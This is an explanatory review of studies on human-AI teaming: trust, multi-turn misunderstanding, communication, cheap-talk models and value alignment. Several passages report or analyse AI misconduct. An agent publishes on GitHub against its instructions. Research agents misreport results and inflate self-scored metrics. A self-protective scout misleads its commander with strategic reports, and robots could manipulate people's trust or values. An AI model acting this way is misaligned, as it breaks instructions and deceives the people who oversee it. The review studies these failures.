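Trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the students had little reason to distrust the scouts in this game, since the scouts always reached the far corner eventually and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. They also suggest that trust depends on a robot's social intelligence as well as its performance, and that a short game may not change how people see its social intelligence.

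*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports that, in a later simulation, differences between a robot's weights and a person's reduced trust only in high-risk scenarios, which supports the idea that the stakes matter.

What people say about a robot can also be a poor guide to how they work with it. In the table-clearing experiment, Gao found almost no correlation (r = 0.019) between how far people said they could rely on a robot and how well they relied on it. Explanations might therefore have changed how the students relied on the scouts without changing their answers about trust.

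### Later research

No replication of the experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026, but several studies have taken up questions it left open. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) examines how such alignment affects trust and team performance. It also points out that in most earlier research the person either supervises a robot worker or demonstrates ideal behaviour to it. The scouts' game also has a supervisor, but she depends on the scouts for information.

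*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) drops the assumption that there is one true set of weights for the robot to discover. The person and the robot each have their own weights, so their values can conflict, which the scouts' game does not allow. The researchers compare a robot that adapts to the person with one that does not.

The scouts' designers planned to try the approach on more tasks and on physical robots, and to align beliefs and intentions as well as values, according to *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023) from BIGAI, the Beijing institute where some of them work. One of the designers, Zilong Zheng, later worked on household robots with Li, Jiao and colleagues in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025). Those robots use large language models and must account for both a person's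 preferences and the physical limits of the task.

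## What happens when an AI teammate fails to listen or to speak

Unlike the Scout Exploration experiment, other studies have examined machines that listen or speak badly. These machines include language models that receive a task in pieces and a synthetic pilot that operates a drone with two people.

### Settling on an early guess

People rarely say everything they want in their first message. An AI teammate that listens badly guesses the missing details and starts work, when it should ask about them or wait. When the details arrive, it often patches its old answer instead of starting again. The person then has to notice the mistake, work out which guess caused it and explain the request again, or give up and do the job without help.

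Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how language models handle instructions that arrive over several turns. They took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems, and split each into pieces that together held the same information. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give 3 hours, and must then discard that answer.

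Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, every model did worse on every task when the information was spread over several messages, with an average drop in performance of 39%. Models that received all the pieces in one message did 95% as well as with the original instruction, so dividing the instructions was not what caused the drop. In a smaller test with two models, spreading a task over just two turns caused problems.

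The scoring even favoured the conversations in one respect. A conversation counted as a success if any answer in it was right, so a model that guessed wrong early could try again on later turns, while a model given the complete instruction had only one attempt.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency, as the same model could solve a problem in one conversation and fail it in the next. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times with each model and compared the near-best score (the 90th percentile) with the near-worst (the 10th). In conversations, the near-best scores fell by 16%, but the gap between the two scores more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. When they set the randomness of replies to the minimum, the two models they tested this way still had a gap of about 30 points.

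The models answered too early, relied too much on their own earlier attempts, and neglected the middle of the conversation. They also wrote long replies full of assumptions, which they could later confuse with the user's requirements. Two models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others, and their replies were a third longer.

Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the user's information, using four of the six tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100.

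| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One new piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One new piece per turn, with everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final message contains every detail in both the second and last rows, but the models score 14 to 18 points lower in the last row. The main difference is the conversation before that message, including the models' answers. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one and state the whole task at once.

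The users were simulated, so the results do not show how much trouble this causes people. The simulated users never lost patience and always supplied enough information in the end. Laban and colleagues expect the losses in real conversations to be larger.

### Asking questions and checking understanding

People build common ground through acts such as asking what someone meant or acknowledging what they have heard. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared how people and a range of language models use these acts, and found poor agreement between them. The models that Laban and colleagues tested often asked for clarification in early trials, but many also offered full solutions before they had enough information.

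Scoring a model only on finished answers can encourage it to guess, because asking a question uses a turn without earning credit. *CollabLLM* (2025) aims to turn models from passive responders into active collaborators. In its user study, people rated a writing assistant from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges. The description of a good score (7 or 8) included follow-up questions that moved the document forward, so an assistant could earn that score by asking as well as by writing.

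Training can also teach a model to cope with information that comes in pieces. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used the same model as teacher and student. The teacher received the whole task in one message, while the student received it over several turns and learned to match the teacher's behaviour. After training, fairly small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) from four families reached 92–100% of their single-message performance when the task was spread over several turns. Since no stronger model taught them, they must already have been able to solve most of the tasks. Chen and colleagues write that frontier models also still do worse when information comes in pieces.

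*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a growing mismatch between what the user wants and how the model interprets her request. It proposes a mediator that rewrites her messages to make her goal explicit before they reach the model. This recovered much of the lost performance in various models. But the mediator also has to infer her goal, and if it gets the goal wrong, she may not find out unless it shows her the rewritten message.

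### Understanding an instruction without following it

Better questions help only when an AI teammate has misunderstood an instruction. It may also understand the instruction but do something else, because of a faulty program, a shortcut or some aim of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI described an agent that posted publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing website, against its instructions.

One way to tell whether an AI teammate has misunderstood an instruction or disregarded it is to ask it to restate the instruction before it acts. If it restates "do not publish this" as "publish this when it is ready", the person can correct it. If it restates the instruction correctly and publishes anyway, explaining again is unlikely to help, and the person would do better to remove its permission to publish.

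### A pilot that volunteers little

A machine that fails to speak causes different problems. If it doesn't share a fact that a human teammate needs, such as how fast the drone is flying, she must realise that she needs it, interrupt her work to ask, and ask again if no answer comes. By then, it may be too late to use the fact. If the machine also doesn't say what information it needs, she can't tell what would be useful to report.

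In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) studied three-person crews that flew a simulated drone and photographed targets. The navigator told the pilot about each upcoming waypoint and its speed and altitude limits. The pilot and the photographer agreed on a speed and altitude that suited the camera. The photographer then told the other two whether the picture was good, so the drone could move on. The crews sent all their messages by text chat.

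Each of the 30 crews had one of three kinds of pilot. The synthetic pilot was a computer model of human thinking with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. The novice pilot was a participant with no more experience than the other two crew members. The expert pilot was an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

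| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
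| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |

Crews with the synthetic pilot gave the fewest status updates and repeated their requests the most. The pilot's poor communication made these crews slower and less efficient at processing each target than crews with a novice pilot, but the two groups' mission scores did not differ significantly.

Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with the synthetic pilot asked for information more than they volunteered it, but their counts are more mixed. These crews asked fewer questions about one another's status than the other crews, even in the last mission, so they seem to have exchanged less information both ways. The other crews asked fewer questions as they gained experience, which may mean they learned to anticipate what their teammates needed. Crews with the synthetic pilot showed no such change.

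The synthetic pilot could fly well. In 120 test runs with simple software in the other two roles, it averaged 889 points, compared with 608 when it flew with people. Its scores with people also varied about three times as much as the novices' did. Working with people evidently exposed weaknesses that the software partners did not, although technical faults may also have affected its scores.

One of these weaknesses was in listening. The pilot struggled with ordinary chat, so the experimenters gave people message templates and told them to avoid abbreviations and misspellings and to put everything about a waypoint in one message. Otherwise, if the navigator named the next waypoint and the photographer then asked for more altitude at the current one, the pilot might apply that request to the wrong waypoint. Because people partly compensated for the pilot's poor listening, the results can't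 isolate the effect of its poor speaking.

The comparison probably also makes the synthetic pilot look better than it was. In four missions, it stopped interacting with the crew even when people wrote to it clearly and on time. The researchers treated the scores from those missions as missing and estimated them statistically, so the results exclude the most complete breakdowns in communication.

Crews with the expert pilot did best on every performance measure in the table. Their odds of overcoming an unexpected event, such as a new target, were about four times those of the novice crews and seven times those of the crews with the synthetic pilot. Some of this advantage came from the pilot's greater skill, but Cooke and colleagues attribute much of it to how the expert moved information around the crew. Simply sending more messages might not have worked as well, since teammates need time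 to read them.

Just believing that a teammate is a machine can change how people communicate. In an earlier experiment by the same team, every pilot was human, but the researchers told half of the crews that their pilot was synthetic. Those crews made more suggestions and gave more positive feedback in later missions. They also liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload. Part of the difference between human crews and mixed crews may therefore come from what people expect of a machine.

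### Silence and trust

In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, by Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, the pilot never volunteered information. The 60 participants, in 30 crews, believed the pilot was an AI, but an experimenter played the role from a script. After a normal first mission, the experimenters introduced faults into the next four. Some faults affected the displays or the chat, while others made the pilot misbehave, for example by flying to an enemy waypoint and giving deceptive answers about it.

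The photographer and the navigator sent each other more unprompted information during the faulty missions. The navigator also sent more to the pilot, and gave it more unprompted information than any other team member gave anyone. Bhatti and colleagues report that sending unprompted information was associated with greater trust between the two people, but not with greater trust in the pilot.

Trust in the pilot fell during the faulty missions, probably because it misbehaved. Its silence can't explain the fall, because it was just as silent in the first mission. None of the pilots volunteered information, so the experiment can't show whether doing so would have made the pilot more trusted. It is also unclear whether the two people trusted each other because they shared information, or the other way round.

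### Speech that misleads

A person whose AI teammate gives her a misleading answer may stop looking for information, whereas she would know she still needed it if the teammate had stayed silent. As she acts on the answer and others build on her work, the mistake becomes harder to trace.

An AI's explanations can mislead people without anyone intending it. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice even when it was wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and explanations raise acceptance from 70% to 85% whether it is right or wrong. People then accept 12 more correct recommendations and 3 more wrong ones. The explanations help overall only if accepting a wrong recommendation does less than four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. Researchers have to measure acceptance of right and wrong advice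 separately to find out whether an explanation helps people judge advice.

A machine can also influence a team through its choice of words. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two experiments. In one, 20 teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. An AI "Puzzle Master" played recorded messages at fixed times and could not hear the team. Half of the teams got useful hints, and the other half got misleading or irrelevant ones. The voice sounded human for some teams and robotic for others.

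The researchers then checked whether a team that had been saying "diamonds", for example, switched to "gems" after the voice used that word. For the central terms of the puzzle, the AI's share of the vocabulary rose by 15 percentage points when the AI was helpful and sounded human, but did not rise when it was unhelpful and sounded robotic. For minor terms, however, teams with an unhelpful AI used its words about 11 points more. Teams also talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned, although 77% of participants did not consider the AI a team member.

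A team can adopt a word without accepting a wrong answer, and there were only five teams in each condition. The shift in attention is more worrying, because a team that spends several minutes discussing an irrelevant clue has less time for the puzzle, even if nobody believes the clue.

In their other experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT and then discussed the work with an interviewer. Some had used a version that wrote warmly, and others a formal one. People used an average of 3.00 words per utterance from the version they had worked with, compared with 2.79 from the other version. The difference is about one extra word in every five utterances, so the influence was small.

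AI agents also misreport their own work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies of this. Kim and colleagues found that most of the papers that frontier agents wrote on open research problems contained results that did not match the agents' logs. The agents had checked their work leniently and had not gone back far enough when something failed. Zhong and colleagues asked agents to improve scientific models and let the agents score their own results. The agents inflated the scores, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data or writing the expected outputs into the program.

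A reader of the final report may not notice these failures. Luo and colleagues found that people could detect them much more effectively with the full record and the code than with the manuscript alone. Zhong and colleagues had a separate agent score the work on data the first agent had not seen, and another agent check each claimed improvement against the record.

### Who catches the mistakes in a laboratory

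Luthra and colleagues kept a complete record of the messages in three real experiments at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. One scientist worked with a team of AI agents to map samples made of tiny crystals. A lead agent passed her requests to specialists that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew the results. (The scientist's sex is not recorded, and "she" is used here for convenience.)

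The lead agent sent about 70% of the messages. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but sent most of the messages that proposed ideas and 52% to 74% of those that asked questions.

In 59–68% of corrections, more than one participant was involved in making, noticing or fixing the mistake. One participant did all three in only 7–13%. The lead agent introduced about half of the mistakes and noticed many of them itself, but the scientist caught some that the agents had missed. In one case, the scientist asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The agents understood the instruction and the lead agent confirmed the setting, but the program did not apply it. This became clear only from a plot, which showed that the points were still 0.05 mm apart.

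The lead agent also corrected the scientist, who once gave the wrong data folder and once gave a value that was wrong by a factor of ten. An agent that only carried out orders would have analysed the wrong data.

In the second experiment, the lead agent could hold less of the conversation at a time and had to condense it 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other experiments. The specialists corrected many of its statements about their own programs. Luthra and colleagues suggest that the lost context may explain these errors. If so, the agent had lost information that its teammates had given it.

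These patterns come from one scientist in one laboratory, and the record contains only mistakes that somebody noticed. A language model did most of the labelling. A person checked a sample of the chains linking mistakes or decisions to their sources and confirmed between 62% and 86% of them. The study had no comparison team with fewer messages, so it shows how participants corrected one another but not how much those corrections helped the experiments.

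### When the agent and the user must both act

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much a team's performance drops when an AI agent has to work through another person. The agent provides technical support for a mobile phone company. It can see the customer's account and change her plan, but only she can see her phone and change its settings. If her mobile data isn't working because the phone is in airplane mode, the agent has to ask what the screen shows and tell her what to switch off. Each side has information and controls that the other lacks, so both have to listen and speak.

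Another language model played the customer. On 114 such tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 34% of the time, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. These models date from early 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how often current agents fail.

Barres and colleagues then gave the agent control of both the phone and the account, along with a written summary of the problem. Compared with this version, success was 18% lower for GPT-4.1 and 25% lower for o4-mini when the agent had to guide a customer. In a third version, the agent had to work with the customer but received the full list of actions that would solve the problem. Both models did better than in the ordinary version, so part of the difficulty was also working out what to do.

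Communication accounts for only part of the drop of 18% or 25%, because an agent without a customer also has direct control of every setting and a summary that includes the conditions for success. The simulated customer sometimes made mistakes too, and in 3 of the 50 conversations that the researchers checked, these were serious enough to prevent a solution. Agents that had to guide a customer almost never solved problems that needed more than seven actions, but agents working alone also did much worse on these than on short problems.

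Agents also generally did better when the customer was an office administrator who asked questions and confirmed each step than when the customer was a retired librarian who became flustered and volunteered no information. A good listener would have adapted to the librarian by asking more questions and using simpler words.

To isolate the effect of the agent's communication on performance, researchers could leave the phone with the customer but have a program play her part, answering every question truthfully and carrying out every clear request. They would also need to give the agent the same summary in both versions. Any remaining drop in performance would then come from questions the agent failed to ask and instructions it failed to make clear.

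## When the human and the machine want different things

In the phone-support tests, the agent and the customer had the same goal, a working phone. The scout whose manufacturer programmed it to protect itself has a different goal from the commander's, however well it knows her weights. It can use that knowledge to predict which report would make her choose the long way round the minefield.

When the machine has no aims of its own and just doesn't fully know the human's, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, it gains nothing by misleading her. She only has to allow for honest mistakes in its reports. When their values conflict, she also has to consider what the machine could gain from a report.

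### How much a biased scout can tell her

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) works out how much information can pass between two parties with different interests. A sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. Economists call the messages cheap talk because they are free and nobody can check them. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of Duke University lecture slides, derives the simplest case. Here the scout is the sender and the commander is the receiver.

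The scout knows how dangerous a road is, as a number m between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The commander doesn't know m and chooses the length of the detour, y. Her loss is (y − m)², so the best detour for her has length m. The scout's loss is (y − m − b)², so the best detour for it has length m + b. Both know b.

Exact reports can't work because the scout would exaggerate the danger. If b were 0.05 and she believed every report, a scout that saw a danger of 0.30 would report 0.35. She would then subtract 0.05 from every report, and the scout would add more to compensate.

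Rough reports can work. Suppose the scout says only which of several intervals m falls in, and she chooses the midpoint of that interval. To exaggerate, the scout must now jump to the next interval, which may give it a much longer detour than it wants. The arrangement is stable if a scout that sees a danger exactly on a boundary, aᵢ, is indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. The detour it wants, aᵢ + b, must then lie halfway between the two midpoints:

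aᵢ + b = ½ [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2].

This rearranges to

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b,

so each interval is longer than the one before it by 4b. If the first interval has length a₁, then N intervals have a total length of Na₁ + 2N(N − 1)b. This total must equal 1, and a₁ must be positive, so N different messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the scout can use at most three. The first interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 0.133, and the second is 0.2 longer.

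| Message | Danger the scout saw | Detour she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| "Slight" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Moderate" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "Severe" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

A scout that sees a danger of 0.30 wants its human teammate to take a detour of 0.35. She takes a detour of 0.30 if it says "moderate" and 0.733 if it says "severe", so it tells the truth because 0.30 is closer to what it wants. "Severe" covers more than half of the range of possible dangers, so she learns little from it. "Slight" is the most precise message, because a cautious scout has no reason to understate the danger.

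As the bias grows, the messages become fewer and less useful. The last column of the next table shows how much of her average loss the best set of messages removes, compared with choosing a detour without any report.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Reduction in her average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

With only one possible message, the scout's report is the same whatever it saw, so she learns nothing from it. Even with a small bias, she may learn less than the table suggests, because the model also has stable outcomes with fewer messages, including one in which she ignores the scout.

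The scout's bias also increases its own loss. With b = 0.05, its average loss is 0.018. If it could commit to exact reports, she would match the detour to the danger every time, and its loss would be only 0.0025. Both would be better off, but she has no reason to believe the scout if it promises to be honest.

### Where AI teammates differ from the model

The model covers a single message and a single decision. On a mission with many rounds, the commander can compare the scout's reports with what she later finds, and stop believing a scout that exaggerates. This gives the scout a reason to report accurately, but not necessarily throughout the mission. A scout whose goal depends mostly on one late decision could report accurately until then so that the commander believes it when it exaggerates.

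Some claims can also be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, contrasts cheap talk with an approach dating back to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which senders can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the scout can send or withhold a photograph of the road but can't alter the image. A scout that saw the greatest danger will send it, because the commander would choose a shorter detour if it stayed silent. She can then infer that a silent scout saw something less dangerous, so a scout that saw slightly less danger will also send its photograph. The same reasoning applies at each lower level of danger, until silence means that there is none. The commander learns everything despite the conflict, provided she knows that the scout has a photograph. A tamper-proof log could serve the same purpose when an agent misreports its work. But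 a claim about priorities, such as "I put time first", is harder to check than a claim about a road.

The commander also may not know how far the scout's goals differ from hers. Jiang describes a 2003 study by Morgan and Stocken of stock analysts whose interests may or may not match those of investors. Even a possible conflict made the analysts' recommendations less precise, and bad news could be credible when good news was not. Similarly, a commander who suspects her scout is too cautious has more reason to believe it when it calls a road safe than when it calls one dangerous.

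Finally, engineers can change a machine's weights. In one of Jiang's examples, a chief executive relies on a regional manager who wants to invest too much, and she can't simply reset his ambitions. A scout's designers, by contrast, could cut its bias from 0.05 to 0.01, which would allow seven messages instead of three. A robot could also reduce its own bias by learning and adopting a person's weights.

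### Robots that adopt a person's weights

Shreyas Bhat and colleagues tested such a robot in two experiments, reported in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*. Each participant played a soldier searching 40 sites for gunmen. Before each site, a drone estimated the chance of a threat, and an AI adviser recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds, while meeting a gunman without it reduced the soldier's health by 5 points. The adviser had prior information about threats that the participant lacked, but the participant made the final decision.

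The participant and the adviser each had their own weights for health and time. Every participant played three missions, each with a different adviser. One adviser assumed that the participant shared its weights. Another learned the participant's weights from her choices and used them to predict her behaviour, but still planned with its own. The third learned her weights and adopted them.

The informed-start experiment had 30 participants, and its advisers began with an estimate based on earlier players of the same game. The uninformed-start experiment had 24 participants, and its advisers began with no information about what people prefer.

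| Average result | Does not learn | Learns, keeps its own weights | Learns and adopts hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed start** | | | |
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uninformed start** | | | |
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
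| Recommendations followed (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

When the advisers started uninformed, people trusted the adaptive one significantly more, followed it more often, were more willing to rely on it and reported less frustration. The adviser that learned people's weights but kept using its own did hardly better than the one that learned nothing. It comes closest to a machine that understands a person but acts on different weights, and learning people's weights alone did little to increase their trust in it.

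When the adviser had an informed start, adapting brought no benefit. The only significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive adviser than on the one that did not learn. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive adviser's small adjustments made it harder to predict.

The benefit of adapting therefore depends on how bad the starting weights are. In a related simulation, described in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, an injury means a health loss of 10 units, and deploying the armoured robot means a time loss of 10 units. If p is the chance of a threat, an adviser with equal weights compares an expected health loss of 0.5 × 10 × p with a time loss of 0.5 × 10. The health loss is never larger, so the adviser has no reason to recommend protection at any single site, however likely the threat. A person who puts 80% of the weight on health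 would want protection whenever the chance of a threat is above 25%. Earlier players had mostly favoured health, so equal weights would suit few of them.

Performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, even though the researchers scored it using each participant's own weights. They suggest that poor recommendations did little harm because people had enough information to decide for themselves. When a scout acts on its own weights, the commander does not make the decision and so lacks this protection.

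There is also less evidence for adapting than the number of papers suggests. The human study in *Value Alignment and Trust* reports on the same 24 people. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* reports a similar result from 12 students before data collection had finished, so they may be among the 24.

Shared values did not always lead to trust in the simulation. When the simulated person and the adviser both cared almost exclusively about health, trust was generally low. The adviser recommended protection because it was worthwhile on average, but the person judged each recommendation by what happened at that site, so the precaution looked like a waste of time wherever there was no gunman. The researchers suggest that a partly aligned robot might do better, but they did not test one with people.

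### Who should yield

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot that always does as it is told can serve people badly, because people sometimes give orders that don't match what they want. For example, if a commander who has chosen the fastest road all day orders a slow one by mistake, an obedient robot scout will take it, but a scout that infers her preferences from all her orders so far may take the fast one.

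"Should Robots Be Obedient?" defines the advantage of autonomy as the extra reward a robot earns on average compared with following a person's orders, measured by that person's own standards. The paper proves that this advantage is never negative for a robot that has a correct model and always chooses the best action given the person's orders so far. Obeying is one of the robot's options, so it disobeys only when disobeying has a higher expected reward. If the person never makes mistakes, the robot's best policy is always to obey.

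In simulations, the robot obeyed most orders at first and fewer over time, until it followed an order only when that order was the best one. Robots eventually gained more from people who made more mistakes, but learned more slowly from those people.

This result depends on the robot's list of goals. In the simulations, a robot whose list lacked something the person cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always followed orders. For example, the commander might order a longer road to avoid waking a village. If that road is worse for all four of the scout's goals, no set of positive weights on those goals can explain her order, so the scout will disobey it. Irrelevant extra goals were less harmful. They made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

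Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect a missing goal. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether weights fitted to that order alone would have led it to choose the action ordered. If they often would not, its list of goals is probably incomplete, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check helped robots with missing goals and did not harm the others. The researchers conclude that, for now, designers should make robots err on the side of obedience.

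This argument is about unknown values, and it assumes that the robot wants only what the person wants. A scout that protects itself could claim that it took the same detour because it had inferred her real preference, and she could not tell from the detour alone whether that was true. The check for missing goals would not expose it either, because the scout may be able to explain all her orders and still act on its own weighting of the goals.

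There is also a case for not always adapting to the person. Bhat and colleagues mention a rehabilitation robot that must balance a patient's tolerance of pain against her long-term health. If it learned only from the exercises she was willing to do, it might let her stop too early. The patient could choose the balance with her doctor beforehand, rather than leave it to the robot, and the robot could then hold her to it on a bad day.

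### When both sides adapt

In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) criticize current training methods for treating human thinking as fixed. They propose a system in which the human and the machine both adapt, with a penalty on either for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

The main test is a navigation game on an 8 by 8 grid. The AI moves but sees only the 3 by 3 area around it. Its partner sees the whole map and sends short signals, such as a compass direction or a number. Pairs reached the goal in 85.5% of games when both partners adapted to each other, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted.

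A neural network played the human, so the result shows that two programs can learn to work together, but not whether people would adapt in the same way or want to. The version in which only the AI adapted also had no system for learning signals, no component for matching the two sides' internal representations and no instructor to guide the simulated human, and any of these could account for part of the difference. In a separate set of tests on variants of the system, the best success rate was 15.6%, and the main text does not explain why this is so far below 85.5%.

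The two players also shared one reward, so their values did not conflict. The simulated human changed how it communicated and moved. A commander could likewise learn the scouts' signals without changing how she weighs her goals, and this kind of adaptation is compatible with a machine that serves her values. It would be different if she came to care less about bombs because the scouts gave them less weight.

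### When the machine changes what people want

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that harm to human values through interaction with autonomous agents was a prominent risk in this literature. The risk is especially serious for systems that measure success by how closely the human and the machine agree, because an AI scout can increase agreement as much by persuading the commander to adopt its weights as by adopting hers.

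In Sobel and Crawford's model this can't happen, because messages change what the receiver believes about the world but not what she wants, and she allows for the sender's bias. But real people may not know the sender's bias, and in earlier experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice even when it was wrong.

A robot that shares a person's values arguably has no reason to manipulate her, but this doesn't help when their values conflict, which is when she most needs protection. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* describes an earlier simulation in which a robot could manipulate a person's trust unless its designers gave it an extra reward for gaining trust. In this paper, Bhat and colleagues avoid the problem with a different model of how people respond to advice, but only as long as the robot's values match the person's.

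Another reply is to record the person's weights before she meets the machine and score the machine against those, so that the scout gains nothing by persuading her to change them. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. A commander who sees what a bomb does to a village may decide that bombs matter more than she thought, and a scout scored against her original weights would then serve her badly. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process, which allows for such changes but makes it harder to tell when a machine has caused one improperly.

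The penalty in Li and Song's system is a compromise that allows small changes in the simulated human's behaviour and discourages large ones. Because it measures only the size of a change and not its cause, it penalises teaching and manipulation equally when they change behaviour by the same amount. Li and Song acknowledge that how much influence an AI should have over human thinking is more than a technical question. Their games lasted at most 80 steps, too short to show how people might change over months.

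Bhat and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of health against time before each of their three missions. Researchers could use these ratings to look for small shifts towards the weights of the adviser each participant had just worked with. Bhat and colleagues' papers do not report this comparison.

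## What communication costs, and how to decide when to communicate

Even when a person and a machine share a goal, messages between them can hurt the team, because sending and reading messages takes people's attention away from the task. In one experiment, teams with messages in both directions scored lowest, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI teammates must both listen and speak.

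### A kitchen where silence scored highest

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people make burgers with an AI partner in a real-time cooking game. The partner used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to adjust its plans and write its messages. Orders kept arriving, each with a countdown. A team earned 15 to 25 points for a correct burger and lost 10 for a wrong burger or a missed order.

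The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, which differed in who could send messages. Everyone played three games with each of two versions of the partner. One version had a theory-of-mind module, which regularly summarised the person's habits and plans from their actions so far. The researchers excluded 12 of the 80 participants for missing data or passive play. The table gives the average best score of the remaining 68.

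| Who could send messages | People | Partner without the module | Partner with the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the AI | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |

Teams in which both the person and the AI could send messages also had an average of 0.77 more failures, such as missed orders and kitchen fires, than teams in which only the person could.

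Sending a message was awkward because players moved their chefs with the keyboard but had to click one of 11 message buttons with the mouse. Most of the buttons only named an item the team needed. Most people who had the buttons sent fewer than one message per game, and participants said that sending messages added to their work and hurt their play. The AI could write up to ten words at a time, but most people found it hard to pay attention to its messages while cooking and watched its chef instead. Some noticed that its messages did not match its actions.

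The players also had little to tell each other. Both could see the whole kitchen, including what the other was carrying, and both knew what each burger was worth. Zhang and colleagues tried to create a need for messages by giving the burgers overlapping ingredients, so that a single action would not reveal which burger a teammate was making. But a player who kept watching could often work it out. Messages sometimes helped, and some people said they skipped jobs that the AI told them it was already doing.

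The difference between silence and two-way messages was about 13 points without the module and 16 with it, roughly the value of one lettuce burger. This difference is uncertain because the groups were small and scores varied widely. For the partner without the module, the published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from 5 points higher with two-way messages to 32 points lower. Zhang and colleagues analysed both versions of the partner together and report that communication had a significant effect on scores, but they give no test statistic for it in the main text.

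The group in which only the person could send messages is another reason for caution. With the module, these people scored 12 points lower than the silent group, although they hardly used the buttons. Either the buttons distracted people who rarely clicked them, or chance differences between the groups were almost as large as the effect.

Zhang and colleagues used best scores so that poor early games, when people were still learning, would not distort the results. But using best scores favours teams whose results vary. A team that scores 130, 150 and 170 has the same average as a team that scores 150 three times, but its best score is 20 points higher. If messages mainly prevented bad games, best scores would not show the benefit.

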